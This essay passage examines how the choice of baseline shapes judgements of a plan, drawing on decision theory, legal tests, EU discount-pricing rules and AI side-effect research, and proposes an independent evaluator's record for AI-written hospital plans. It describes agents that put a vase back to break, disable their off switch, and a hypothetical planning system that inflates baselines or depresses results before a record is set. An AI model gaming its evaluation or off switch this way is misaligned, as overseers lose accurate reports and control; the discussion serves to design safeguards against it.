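Decision theory offers one way to pick a baseline without taking a moral view. An approver should compare a plan with her best alternative, because that is what she gives up by choosing the plan. Suppose the hospital can adopt only one of the options discussed so far, they all cost the same, and the plan would remove the 5% risk that the old booking software fails.

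| Option | Expected missed appointments | Compared with no change | Compared with the best other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 143.5 | – | 33.5 worse |
| Backup system | 132 | 11.5 better | 22 worse |
| Text reminders | 115 | 28.5 better | 5 worse |
| The plan | 110 | 33.5 better | 5 better |

Three options are better than no change, so a manager who approves anything that counts as an improvement might approve whichever of the three she sees first. Suppose each option is instead compared with the best of the others. If E(A) is the expected number of missed appointments under option A, then A's score is the lowest E among the other options, minus E(A). Unless two options tie for first place, only the best option has a positive score, so the manager would approve the right one even with her crude rule.

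But these scores can't measure how far apart two options are, because each option has its own baseline. The plan is "5 better" and the reminders are "5 worse", which suggests a difference of 10 missed appointments when the real difference is 5. A manager who can see all the expected figures doesn't need the scores, since she can pick the option with the lowest one. The best alternative is most useful as a baseline when she has to vote on one plan by itself.

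The comparison also depends on which options somebody has thought of. If the planning system leaves the text reminders off the list, the best alternative becomes the backup system and the plan looks 22 better instead of 5. The comparison is also useful only for choosing between options. Patients can't use it to judge whether the hospital is getting worse, nor can the board use it to check whether the hospital has kept its promises.

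### Three legal tests and an objection

American constitutional lawyers need a baseline when a government attaches a condition to a benefit. Suppose a city pays for some patients' taxis to hospital, then decides to pay only for patients who stop criticising the city in public. One patient keeps criticising it, so the city stops paying for her taxi. If the city has penalised her for speaking, it has probably violated her rights. If it has only declined to give her a benefit, it may not have, even though her taxi bill is the same either way.

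The legal scholar Seth Kreimer proposed three tests for such cases in *Allocational Sanctions* (1984). The tests are whether the person is worse off than she was before (history), than others in her position (equality), or than she would have been without the condition (prediction).

The tests often agree. The patient had a taxi last year, other patients with the same needs still have one, and the city would presumably have gone on paying for hers, so her loss is a penalty under all three tests. But suppose the city was running out of money and would otherwise have ended the scheme for everyone. She would then have lost the taxi anyway, so her loss is still a penalty under the history and equality tests but not under the prediction test.

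For the hospital's plan, the history test sets the baseline at the present figure of 100, the prediction test at the forecast of 130, and the equality test at the figure similar hospitals achieve. None of them gives 400 as the effect of the plan, so the tests narrow the choice of baseline considerably but don't settle it.

The law professor Cass Sunstein raised a deeper objection to relying on history in his 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy*, which concerns *Lochner v. New York*. In that 1905 case, as Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts, the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a New York law that barred bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. On Sunstein's reading, the court of that era treated the existing distribution of wealth and entitlements as natural and neutral, and saw changes to it as interference. But property and contracts also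 depend on law. A baker's bargaining position in 1905 reflected rules made by judges and legislators, so leaving those rules in place was also a choice.

Whether the judges thought this way is disputed. Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, examines Sunstein's historical claims, including the claim that the court regarded the common law as "part of nature rather than a legal construct". Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, called Bernstein's article an extremely valuable but incomplete addition, and said that his own article "was not a work of legal history". The objection to the baseline doesn't depend on the history. It is a mistake to assume that an arrangement is neutral because it already exists, even if no judge ever did so.

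The objection shows that the status quo needs a defence, but it doesn't rule one out. People make plans around existing rules, and anyone can check what those rules are. A patient who has arranged her work around a free taxi has grounds for complaint when the service stops, even if she was never entitled to it.

### The culprit standing by

Philosophers who write about harm often use something like the prediction test. On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. This account fits most cases well. It explains why the plan helps the hospital's patients even though missed appointments will rise from 100 to 110. Without the plan, they would rise to 130.

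The counterfactual account fails when a second culprit stands ready. Suppose an angry supplier deletes the hospital's booking records one morning, and patients miss 50 appointments as a result. A second supplier was going to delete the same records at lunchtime, which would have caused the same 50 missed appointments. The patients would have been no better off if the first supplier had held back, so on this account he harmed nobody. The second supplier never did anything, so he harmed nobody either. The account therefore implies that neither supplier harmed the patients, even though the first one deleted the records and caused them to miss their appointments.

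The obvious repair is to compare what happened with a world in which neither supplier touches the records. But then somebody has to decide which other causes to remove as well. Suppose that the backup threat had been a burst pipe above the server room and not a second supplier. Some people would say that the first supplier still did the full damage, and others that he only brought it forward by a few hours. Those who would remove the second supplier but keep the pipe are probably relying on the thought that he had no right to do it. That is a moral judgement, and no forecast can supply it. (AI companies that excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous one keep the second supplier in the baseline.)

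The plain counterfactual is still the right comparison for some purposes. A security guard who can stop only the first supplier will save no appointments by doing so, and should probably spend the morning copying the records instead. But the first supplier doesn't deserve to be excused on the grounds that the appointments would have been lost anyway.

### AI agents that pay for side effects

Programmers can't leave such questions vague when they write a baseline into software. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked on agents that learn by collecting rewards. An agent with the task of carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because nobody thought to tell it not to. Its designers can't list everything it should leave alone, so they subtract a general penalty for disturbing its surroundings:

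total reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state that the agent's action leads to, and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets how much that distance matters. The designers want β to be large enough to protect the vase, but small enough that an agent told to make an omelette will still break eggs.

Krakovna and colleagues compared three choices of s′, each of which can give the agent a reason to do something its designers don't want.

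| Baseline | What the agent's present state is compared with | Unwanted incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | To stop changes that others make |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | To undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action | To ignore delayed damage, or damage that doing nothing would also cause |

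In one test, set in a small simulated world made of squares, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, and touching the sushi doesn't help it get there faster. But the starting state can't be restored once the human has eaten the sushi, so with the starting-state baseline and either of the two more refined versions of d, the agent took the sushi off the belt. Similarly, a planning system with this baseline might turn new patients away to keep missed appointments at 100.

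The inaction baseline solves this problem, because the human would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. It fails in another world, where a vase is moving towards the end of a belt and will break when it gets there. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back on so that it would break.

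On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in this world, while agents that learned to put the vase back scored 0, so the safety measure itself caused the damage. Similarly, a hospital planning system that won approval for cutting missed appointments from 130 to 110 would then have an incentive to bring back the 20 it had prevented.

Stepwise inaction, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted from work by Turner and colleagues, removes the agent's reason to put the vase back. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and the new state then becomes part of the baseline. However, a simple version misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it also breaks in the baseline. The researchers therefore simulated what would happen after the action and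 after inaction, with the agent idle from then on in both cases, and compared the two futures.

With this correction and either of the refined versions of d, the agents behaved well in both worlds. But Krakovna and colleagues point out a remaining flaw. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats counts as no damage compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. This worst-case counterfactual follows from the definition of doing nothing, and nobody chose it to flatter the agent. A better default would be to keep following the road, but the researchers say that such defaults are hard to define for every task at once.

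A good baseline also needs a good measure of distance. One simple measure depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, so it gives the maximum penalty for anything irreversible, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. The researchers' alternative, relative reachability, looks at every possible state x:

d(s, s′) = the average over all x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R(s, x) is high if the agent can easily get from s to x, so the measure counts how many options the agent has closed off compared with the baseline. Breaking a hundred vases closes off more options than breaking one.

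No baseline did best in every test. In another test, the agent could disable its own off switch. Agents using the starting-state baseline, which had failed the sushi test, left the switch alone, while those using the inaction baseline disabled it if their penalty counted lost options but not new ones.

These worlds are very simple, and the researchers used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A real agent would have to forecast that. Later work has still needed a baseline. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), several of the same researchers rewarded agents for remaining able to do other tasks later. This again gave agents a reason to interfere with other people's irreversible actions, so the researchers added a default course of action, such as doing nothing, as a baseline.

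### A baseline for each question

The three baselines for AI agents measure different things. The starting state shows whether the world has changed, inaction shows whether the agent's presence has changed it, and stepwise inaction shows whether the agent's last action did. An agent misbehaves when its designers care about one kind of change but penalise it for another. The hospital's baselines can also be sorted by what they measure.

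| Question | Baseline | The plan's 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Will patients miss more appointments than they do now? | Present figure, 100 | 10 worse |
| What would approval achieve, compared with doing nothing? | Expected figure without the plan, 143.5 | 33.5 better |
| Is the plan the best option? | Best alternative, 115 | 5 better |
| Will the hospital do what it promised? | Last year's target, 80 | 30 short |

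The third premise is therefore false as it stands. The question being asked usually determines the baseline, and the answer is then correct or incorrect. The sceptic is right, however, that "the plan is an improvement" is neither true nor false until someone says what the plan is supposed to improve on.

Sometimes there is no neutral way to choose which question a baseline should address, but an approver's question comes from the decision she has to make. A manager deciding whether to approve a plan needs to know what will happen if she approves it and what will happen if she does something else. If the planning system uses a baseline suited to a different question because the result sounds better, she can object that her question hasn't been answered.

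This rules out many of the baselines that proposers choose. She can't use the worst case of 400 to see what her signature would change, or a target revised last week to check whether the hospital kept last year's promise.

Questions about fairness and blame are harder because choosing the baseline is part of answering them. Two people can agree on all four tax bills in Schelling's example, and on all their effects, and still disagree about whether the childless couple is paying extra or the parents are paying less.

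## Giving approvers a fixed reference

Even when a manager knows which question she needs answered, the proposer usually supplies the baseline. A fixed reference, the same for every proposal, takes that choice away from the proposer. The table applies five designs for such a reference to the hospital, which could also combine them.

| Design | In the hospital | What it stops | What it leaves open |
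|---|---|---|---|
| A formula | Every plan counts from the lowest monthly figure of the past year | Picking a flattering figure at the last minute | Influencing the past year's figures |
| An independent forecaster | Another office forecasts what happens without the plan | Padding the forecast | Honest errors, and pressure on the office |
| A frozen original | The target of 80 stays beside any new target | Quietly dropping a target after missing it | Setting an easy target at the start |
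| Several baselines together | 110 appears next to 80, 100, 130 and 400 | Hiding the unflattering comparisons | Readers using the flattering one anyway |
| Levels, with a row for "no plan" | 130 without the plan, 110 with it | Hiding the total, or the result of refusing | A padded figure in the "no plan" row |

### The lowest price of the last 30 days

The best-documented formula is a European rule about discounts. A shop that advertises a discount is a proposer, and the customer is the approver. The customer usually doesn't know what the shop charged last month. *Framing Price Increase as Discount* describes how a seller can exploit this by raising a price and introducing a higher list price at the same time. A lamp that cost €40 yesterday might cost €45 today, next to a crossed-out €60.

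An EU directive, amended in 2019, requires a shop that announces a price reduction to state the lowest price it charged over at least the previous 30 days. The lamp's seller would have to state €40, which would make it obvious that the price had gone up.

But the directive didn't specify whether the shop also had to calculate the discount from that price. The supermarket chain Aldi Süd advertised bananas at €1.29 next to a crossed-out €1.69, its most recent price. The advertised discount was 23% (Euronews, 2024). A notice beside the offer gave the lowest price of the last 30 days, which was also €1.29, so customers could see from the advertisement that the bananas had been just as cheap at some point in the previous month.

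A German consumers' association argued that stating the lowest recent price wasn't enough, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in September 2024 (*A price reduction announced in an advertisement*, 2024). A shop must calculate the percentage discount from that price, and must also base on it any slogan that stresses how good the offer is, such as "price highlight". If p is the lowest recent price and s is the sale price, the discount is (p − s)/p. For the bananas, that is (1.29 − 1.29)/1.29, or zero.

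The law firm White & Case's *New ECJ Judgement on the Price Indication Directive* says the court reasoned that merely mentioning the lowest price would not do enough to prevent misleading advertising. Research by the European Commission, in which Poland's consumer protection authority (UOKiK) took part, supports this. UOKiK's *Is the discount obvious to everyone* (2026) reports that most participants believed the percentage discounts they saw. They missed the problem even when the page showed both the correct earlier price and the higher one used to calculate the misleading percentage. UOKiK gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the result suggests that approvers may not do the subtraction themselves.

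### Compliance and prices

Many shops break this simple rule. For the European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026), authorities from 25 countries checked the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales of 314 online traders and found that 30% referenced their discounts incorrectly. About a third displayed price comparisons, and 60% of those did not clearly explain where the reference price came from. If the authorities picked traders they already suspected, the problem is less common among shops in general.

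Some countries have prosecuted or fined shops. Ireland's consumer authority, the CCPC (2026), lists Boots, DID Electrical and Brown Thomas Arnotts among the retailers it has successfully prosecuted. In January 2026 Poland's UOKiK announced fines of 30,945,000 zloty for Zalando and 5,910,900 zloty for the company responsible for Temu, about €8.8 million in all. Neither decision was final, and Notes from Poland's *Poland fines Zalando and Temu €8.8m over discount manipulation* (2026) reports that Zalando planned to appeal.

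The Polish findings show that a proposer can cheat even when a formula fixes the baseline, if the proposer supplies the number that goes into the formula. UOKiK found that Zalando had repeatedly changed the stated "lowest price in the 30 days before" a reduction although the selling price had stayed the same. Raising that figure made the advertised discount larger. One customer complained of buying shoes for 130 zloty and finding them the next day at 255, supposedly 20% below a 30-day low of 319.

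The rule may also have raised prices. *EU Discount Regulation Leads to Higher Prices*, from the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics, summarises a study by its researchers Reinhold Kesler and Alexander Rasch. They compared Amazon prices in Germany and France with those in Britain and the United States, before and after the rule took effect. Advertised discounts fell by about 16 percentage points, roughly half their earlier level. Sellers cut prices about 10% less often, and average prices rose by 1 to 2%.

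Kesler and Rasch explain this with a model in which discounts make sellers compete harder, so limiting how discounts are advertised weakens competition. The estimate would be wrong if prices in the four countries would have diverged anyway. But the effects were stronger in France, where Amazon sellers had largely adopted the rule, and in product categories that had relied heavily on discounts, which makes a coincidence less likely. The study doesn't show whether more honest discounts helped buyers make better choices, so we don't know whether buyers gained or lost overall.

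The formula might discourage price cuts for another reason. A shop that sells a €50 kettle for €30 on one day has to measure discounts from €30 for the next month, so a later offer of €40 would count as a price increase. The hospital would face the same problem if it had to compare every plan with the best month of the past year. One unusually good month, with 70 missed appointments, would make every plan look worse for a year, so staff would have a reason to avoid such months.

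### Getting round a formula

A seller who knows the formula can set prices in advance to suit it. In *How to plan a perfect sale price after the Omnibus Directive*, the pricing software company Pricen simulates the sale of a chair whose price has dropped from €500 to €450. Thirty-one days before the campaign, the shop has to decide whether to raise the price to get a better comparison. If it charged €500 for those 31 days and then went back to €450, the 30-day formula would let it advertise 10% off, even though the chair cost €450 a month earlier.

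This is harder than making up a crossed-out price, because the shop has to charge €500 for a month and will probably sell fewer chairs. A formula based on real past figures can still be manipulated, but the manipulator loses something by doing it.

Gaps in the rule's coverage are easier to exploit. White & Case notes that the court did not say exactly what counts as announcing a price reduction, so a shop may be tempted to compare its price with a manufacturer's recommended price instead of its own past price. UOKiK's survey found that people often take such comparisons for real discounts. The court also left open how to treat goods that have been available for less than 30 days. A Luxembourg government leaflet tells shops to use the lowest price since the goods were first offered. For successive discounts, it tells them to count from the price before the first cut, so a coat that goes from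 €100 to €80 and then to €60 is 40% off, not 25%.

Australian law uses a general standard instead of a fixed number of days. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Ltd* (2026), decided on 4 December, a Federal Court judge ruled that Woolworths' "was/now" price tickets were misleading because the products had not sold at the earlier price for "a reasonable period". He took into account that packaged grocery prices are usually fairly stable. Fels (2026), in *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next*, explains that Woolworths had raised the prices of the 12 products in the case, typically for three to four weeks, before advertising them as "Prices Dropped".

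Under the European formula, the older, lower price would still have counted if the rise had lasted less than 30 days, but not if it had lasted five weeks. A judge applying the Australian standard could still object to the five weeks. That flexibility makes enforcement slow. The regulator sued in 2024 over promotions from 2021 to 2023, the judgment came at the end of 2026, and the penalties will follow in 2027. A shop also can't calculate in advance how long is reasonable.

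Other countries have not settled on one formula. Amar Ujala's *ऑनलाइन खरीदारी* (2026) reports that online shops in India will have to show a 30-day lowest price from 1 January 2027. For Britain, *When does a discount become deceptive* (2026), by the consultancy Oxera, discusses a test based on a 2:1 ratio of sales and warns that it may suit some markets but not others. A formula will probably also suit some plans but not others. For example, missed appointments vary from month to month, so the hospital's lowest figure may be due more to luck than to anything the staff did.

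### Letting someone else supply the figure

The Zalando case suggests that someone other than the proposer should both choose the formula and do the calculation. Amazon does both for some of the price comparisons on its site. Its "Typical Price" is the median price customers paid over the last 90 days, excluding promotions, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's fake discount crackdown*. Sellers can also submit a list price, but under rules Amazon tightened in 2026, it doesn't appear as a crossed-out price if it fails Amazon's checks.

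A median is harder to move than a single highest or lowest price, but it can still be abused if it leaves out promotional prices. Suppose 95 of 100 customers bought a lamp at a promotional price of €50 and the other five paid €80. The median of all the prices is €50, while the median without promotions is €80. A seller who is nearly always on promotion could therefore advertise a large discount from a price that few customers paid. Amazon changed the calculation in May 2026 to deal with abuse, but it also has a financial interest, since it earns money when shoppers buy.

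Independence matters more when the baseline is a forecast, because nobody can check a forecast against a receipt. The Congressional Budget Office and Verra's contractors produce baselines that proposers can't write themselves. But an independent baseline protects an approver only if the proposer can't avoid it. The Senate used a different baseline for its tax bill, and some forest projects looked likely to keep their old baselines for another round.

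### Keeping several figures in view

Two of the designs let the proposer choose a baseline but stop it from hiding the others. The narrower one, a frozen original, keeps the first target or estimate beside the latest. The Nunn-McCurdy Act now does this for weapons, and Mullally and Rossi suggest it for the benchmarks in mutual funds' past records. A frozen original works best if the proposer also has to use the original figure to win approval, because an easy target would then make the plan less attractive to approvers.

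Printing all four of the hospital's comparisons together gives a fuller picture, and the manager could no longer mistake any one of them for a complete account. But two make the plan look good and two make it look bad, and she can't tell from the page which one answers her question. Somebody also has to decide which comparisons to list and which to put first.

Evidence on this design is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, three language models gave much steadier advice when the prompt stated the chances of both success and failure. Shoppers in the Commission's research were shown both the correct price and the misleading one and still missed the problem. The tasks were very different, so these results don't show that models read more carefully than people. It may matter that the models were given two consistent descriptions of one risk, while the shoppers were also shown a prominent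 percentage that was wrong.

### Official rules for the "no plan" case

The European formula uses a past figure as the baseline, which suits a buyer who wants to know whether something is cheaper than it was. But a manager can't predict from past figures alone what will happen if she rejects a plan. Official rules for judging public projects therefore call for a forecast of what would happen without the proposal.

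Departments in Britain must follow the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant public spending. It defines "business as usual" as the forecast outcome if current arrangements continue without the proposal. Officials drop options that don't meet the proposal's objectives, but they must keep business as usual on the shortlist even if it doesn't meet them. This makes it hard to show an approver only the options the department likes.

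In describing business as usual, officials also have to consider what people, organisations and public bodies would do without the new policy. In the hospital, they would have to include the receptionists who would start phoning patients if the booking software failed.

The Green Book asks officials to present costs and benefits as absolute levels and to avoid setting business as usual to zero. If the hospital set business as usual to zero, the manager could still rank the plan and the text reminders, but she couldn't tell that patients would miss over 100 appointments a month under either option.

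The guidance warns that overstating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look too attractive, but it largely relies on the people developing a proposal to describe business as usual fairly. It does recommend a useful check, the "switching value", the value an assumption would have to reach for an option to stop being good value. If the plan costs nothing extra, the expected figure without the plan would have to fall from 143.5 to 110 before refusing became just as good. A manager who suspects that the figure is padded, but by less than that, can still approve the plan.

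American agencies analyse the costs and benefits of regulations under Circular A-4. The 2003 version calls for a baseline that reflects the agency's best assessment of the world without the rule, and suggests trying more than one where reasonable baselines would give very different results. The White House budget office replaced that version in November 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts.

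The reversal also affected how much future benefits count. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* notes that the 2023 version used a discount rate of 2% a year, while the older one used 3% and 7%. A benefit of $100 in 20 years is worth about $67 today at 2% and $26 at 7%. An agency could therefore keep the same "no plan" forecast and still reach a different conclusion about a rule by changing the discount rate.

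Environmental review in the United States has become less uniform. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies study the effects of major projects and the alternatives, including no action. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, used to set detailed regulations for all agencies, but in January 2026 it published a final rule removing them. The law firm Pillsbury says that each agency's own procedures are now the main framework. The Interior Department issued its final rule and a new handbook in February (Federal Register, 2026).

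The act itself still requires agencies to analyse any negative environmental effects of not going ahead with a project, so the comparison with no action remains. But an agency that proposes a project may now also write the detailed procedures for comparing it with the alternatives. This gives the proposer more influence over the baseline, even if the agency uses that influence fairly.

### A procedure for AI-written plans

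The following proposed procedure combines several of these designs. It requires an evaluator, either a person or a team, who neither writes plans nor benefits when the manager approves one.

1. Before seeing any plan, the evaluator records the present level, any existing target and a forecast without a plan. The forecast includes the chance and the size of any serious failure. The evaluator also records the date, the data and the method.
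2. The evaluator keeps the record where the planning system can read it but can't change it.
3. The planning system submits the levels it expects from its plan, in the same units and over the same period. A standard template puts them next to the record, and the approver reads this table before the system's own summary.
4. Anyone who changes the record logs the old figure, the new figure, the date, the reason and who asked for the change. The new figure applies to every plan still under consideration, and the old one stays visible.

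Suppose the hospital's evaluator completes the record on 1 March, with the present figure, last year's target and a forecast that includes the 5% risk of a software failure. A week later, the planning system submits its proposal, with the headline "290 fewer missed appointments than in the worst case". Someone else has proposed text-message reminders. The manager first sees this table:

| Option | Ordinary month | If the old software fails | Expected |
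|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 130 | 400 (5% chance) | 143.5 |
| Text reminders | 100 | 400 (5% chance) | 115 |
| The AI system's plan | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The current figure and the target appear underneath, to show whether the hospital is getting worse and whether it is keeping its promises. When the manager reaches the headline, she already knows that the 400 has a 5% chance and that the reminders would do better in an ordinary month. The headline is still true, but it has much less influence on her decision.

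In April, the planning system reports that a new clinic has increased bookings by 10% and proposes raising the "no plan" forecast of missed appointments in an ordinary month from 130 to 143. The evaluator checks the bookings, agrees and logs the change. But the clinic's patients will also miss some appointments if the hospital adopts the plan or another option, so the evaluator has to update those forecasts too. If missed appointments rise in proportion to bookings, the plan's forecast rises from 110 to 121, and its benefit in an ordinary month rises from 20 to 22 fewer missed appointments. Updating only the "no plan" row would have overstated the benefit as 33.

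The record fixes only the baseline. A planning system that can't inflate the 130 can still promise 90 instead of 110, which doubles the apparent benefit from 20 to 40. If developers train the system on approvals, it is likely to become too optimistic in whichever figures it still controls. The Green Book deals with a similar problem by requiring officials to correct their estimates for optimism. The hospital's evaluator could base such a correction on the system's past results. If its earlier plans had delivered three quarters of the reductions it predicted, the evaluator would cut the promised reduction from 20 to 15 and enter 115 in the table.

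This procedure takes time, and an agent that asks for permission every few minutes can't wait for a forecast. But one record can serve every plan for the same problem, so the hospital might need only one a quarter for missed appointments. It could also reserve the procedure for plans that are expensive or hard to undo.

### Where a fixed reference fails

A planning system that already runs part of the hospital could influence the record before anyone writes it. If it sent fewer reminders in February, missed appointments might rise to 120, and a March record based on that month would make the next plan look better. A shop does the same thing when it raises the price of a chair 31 days before a sale. This could happen without a deliberate scheme if the system had learned that plans do better after a bad month.

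Averaging over a longer period makes the baseline harder to manipulate. One month at 120 and eleven at 100 give an average of 101.7. But a yearly average is also slow to reflect a real change, so it goes out of date sooner. Forecasts go out of date too, and the evaluator can update them on fixed dates. If the proposer can ask for a new forecast at any time, it will probably ask when the new figure would help its case.

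An evaluator who works for the hospital's director may also feel pressure not to write a modest "no plan" forecast if the director has publicly praised the new software. Publishing the record, and later comparing it with what happened when the hospital refused a plan, would make habitual exaggeration easier to spot.

Even an accurate record doesn't determine the manager's reference point. If she thinks of 100 missed appointments as normal, the plan will still feel like a loss of 10, although she can now see that refusing it would probably feel worse. The record might also introduce a new reference point. Printing last year's target of 80 prominently on every proposal could make her more willing to gamble each time, because the ambitious version of the plan looks better than the cautious one when she compares both with 80. A fixed reference applies the same comparison to every proposal, but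 it gives whoever designs the form some of the influence that the proposer has lost.

No published trial seems to have tested whether a fixed reference improves approval decisions. The research on European discounts measured prices, compliance and whether shoppers noticed a misleading percentage, and the experiments on language models measured whether their answers changed with the wording. Researchers could easily set up a direct test using past plans whose results are known from controlled comparisons. They could give half the approvers the proposer's summary and the other half the same summary preceded by a table of levels, then count how many good plans each group approved and how many bad ones it rejected. The test would need to include some plans that prevent rare disasters, because a form that helped approvers reject exaggerated claims might also lead them to reject a sensible backup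 system.
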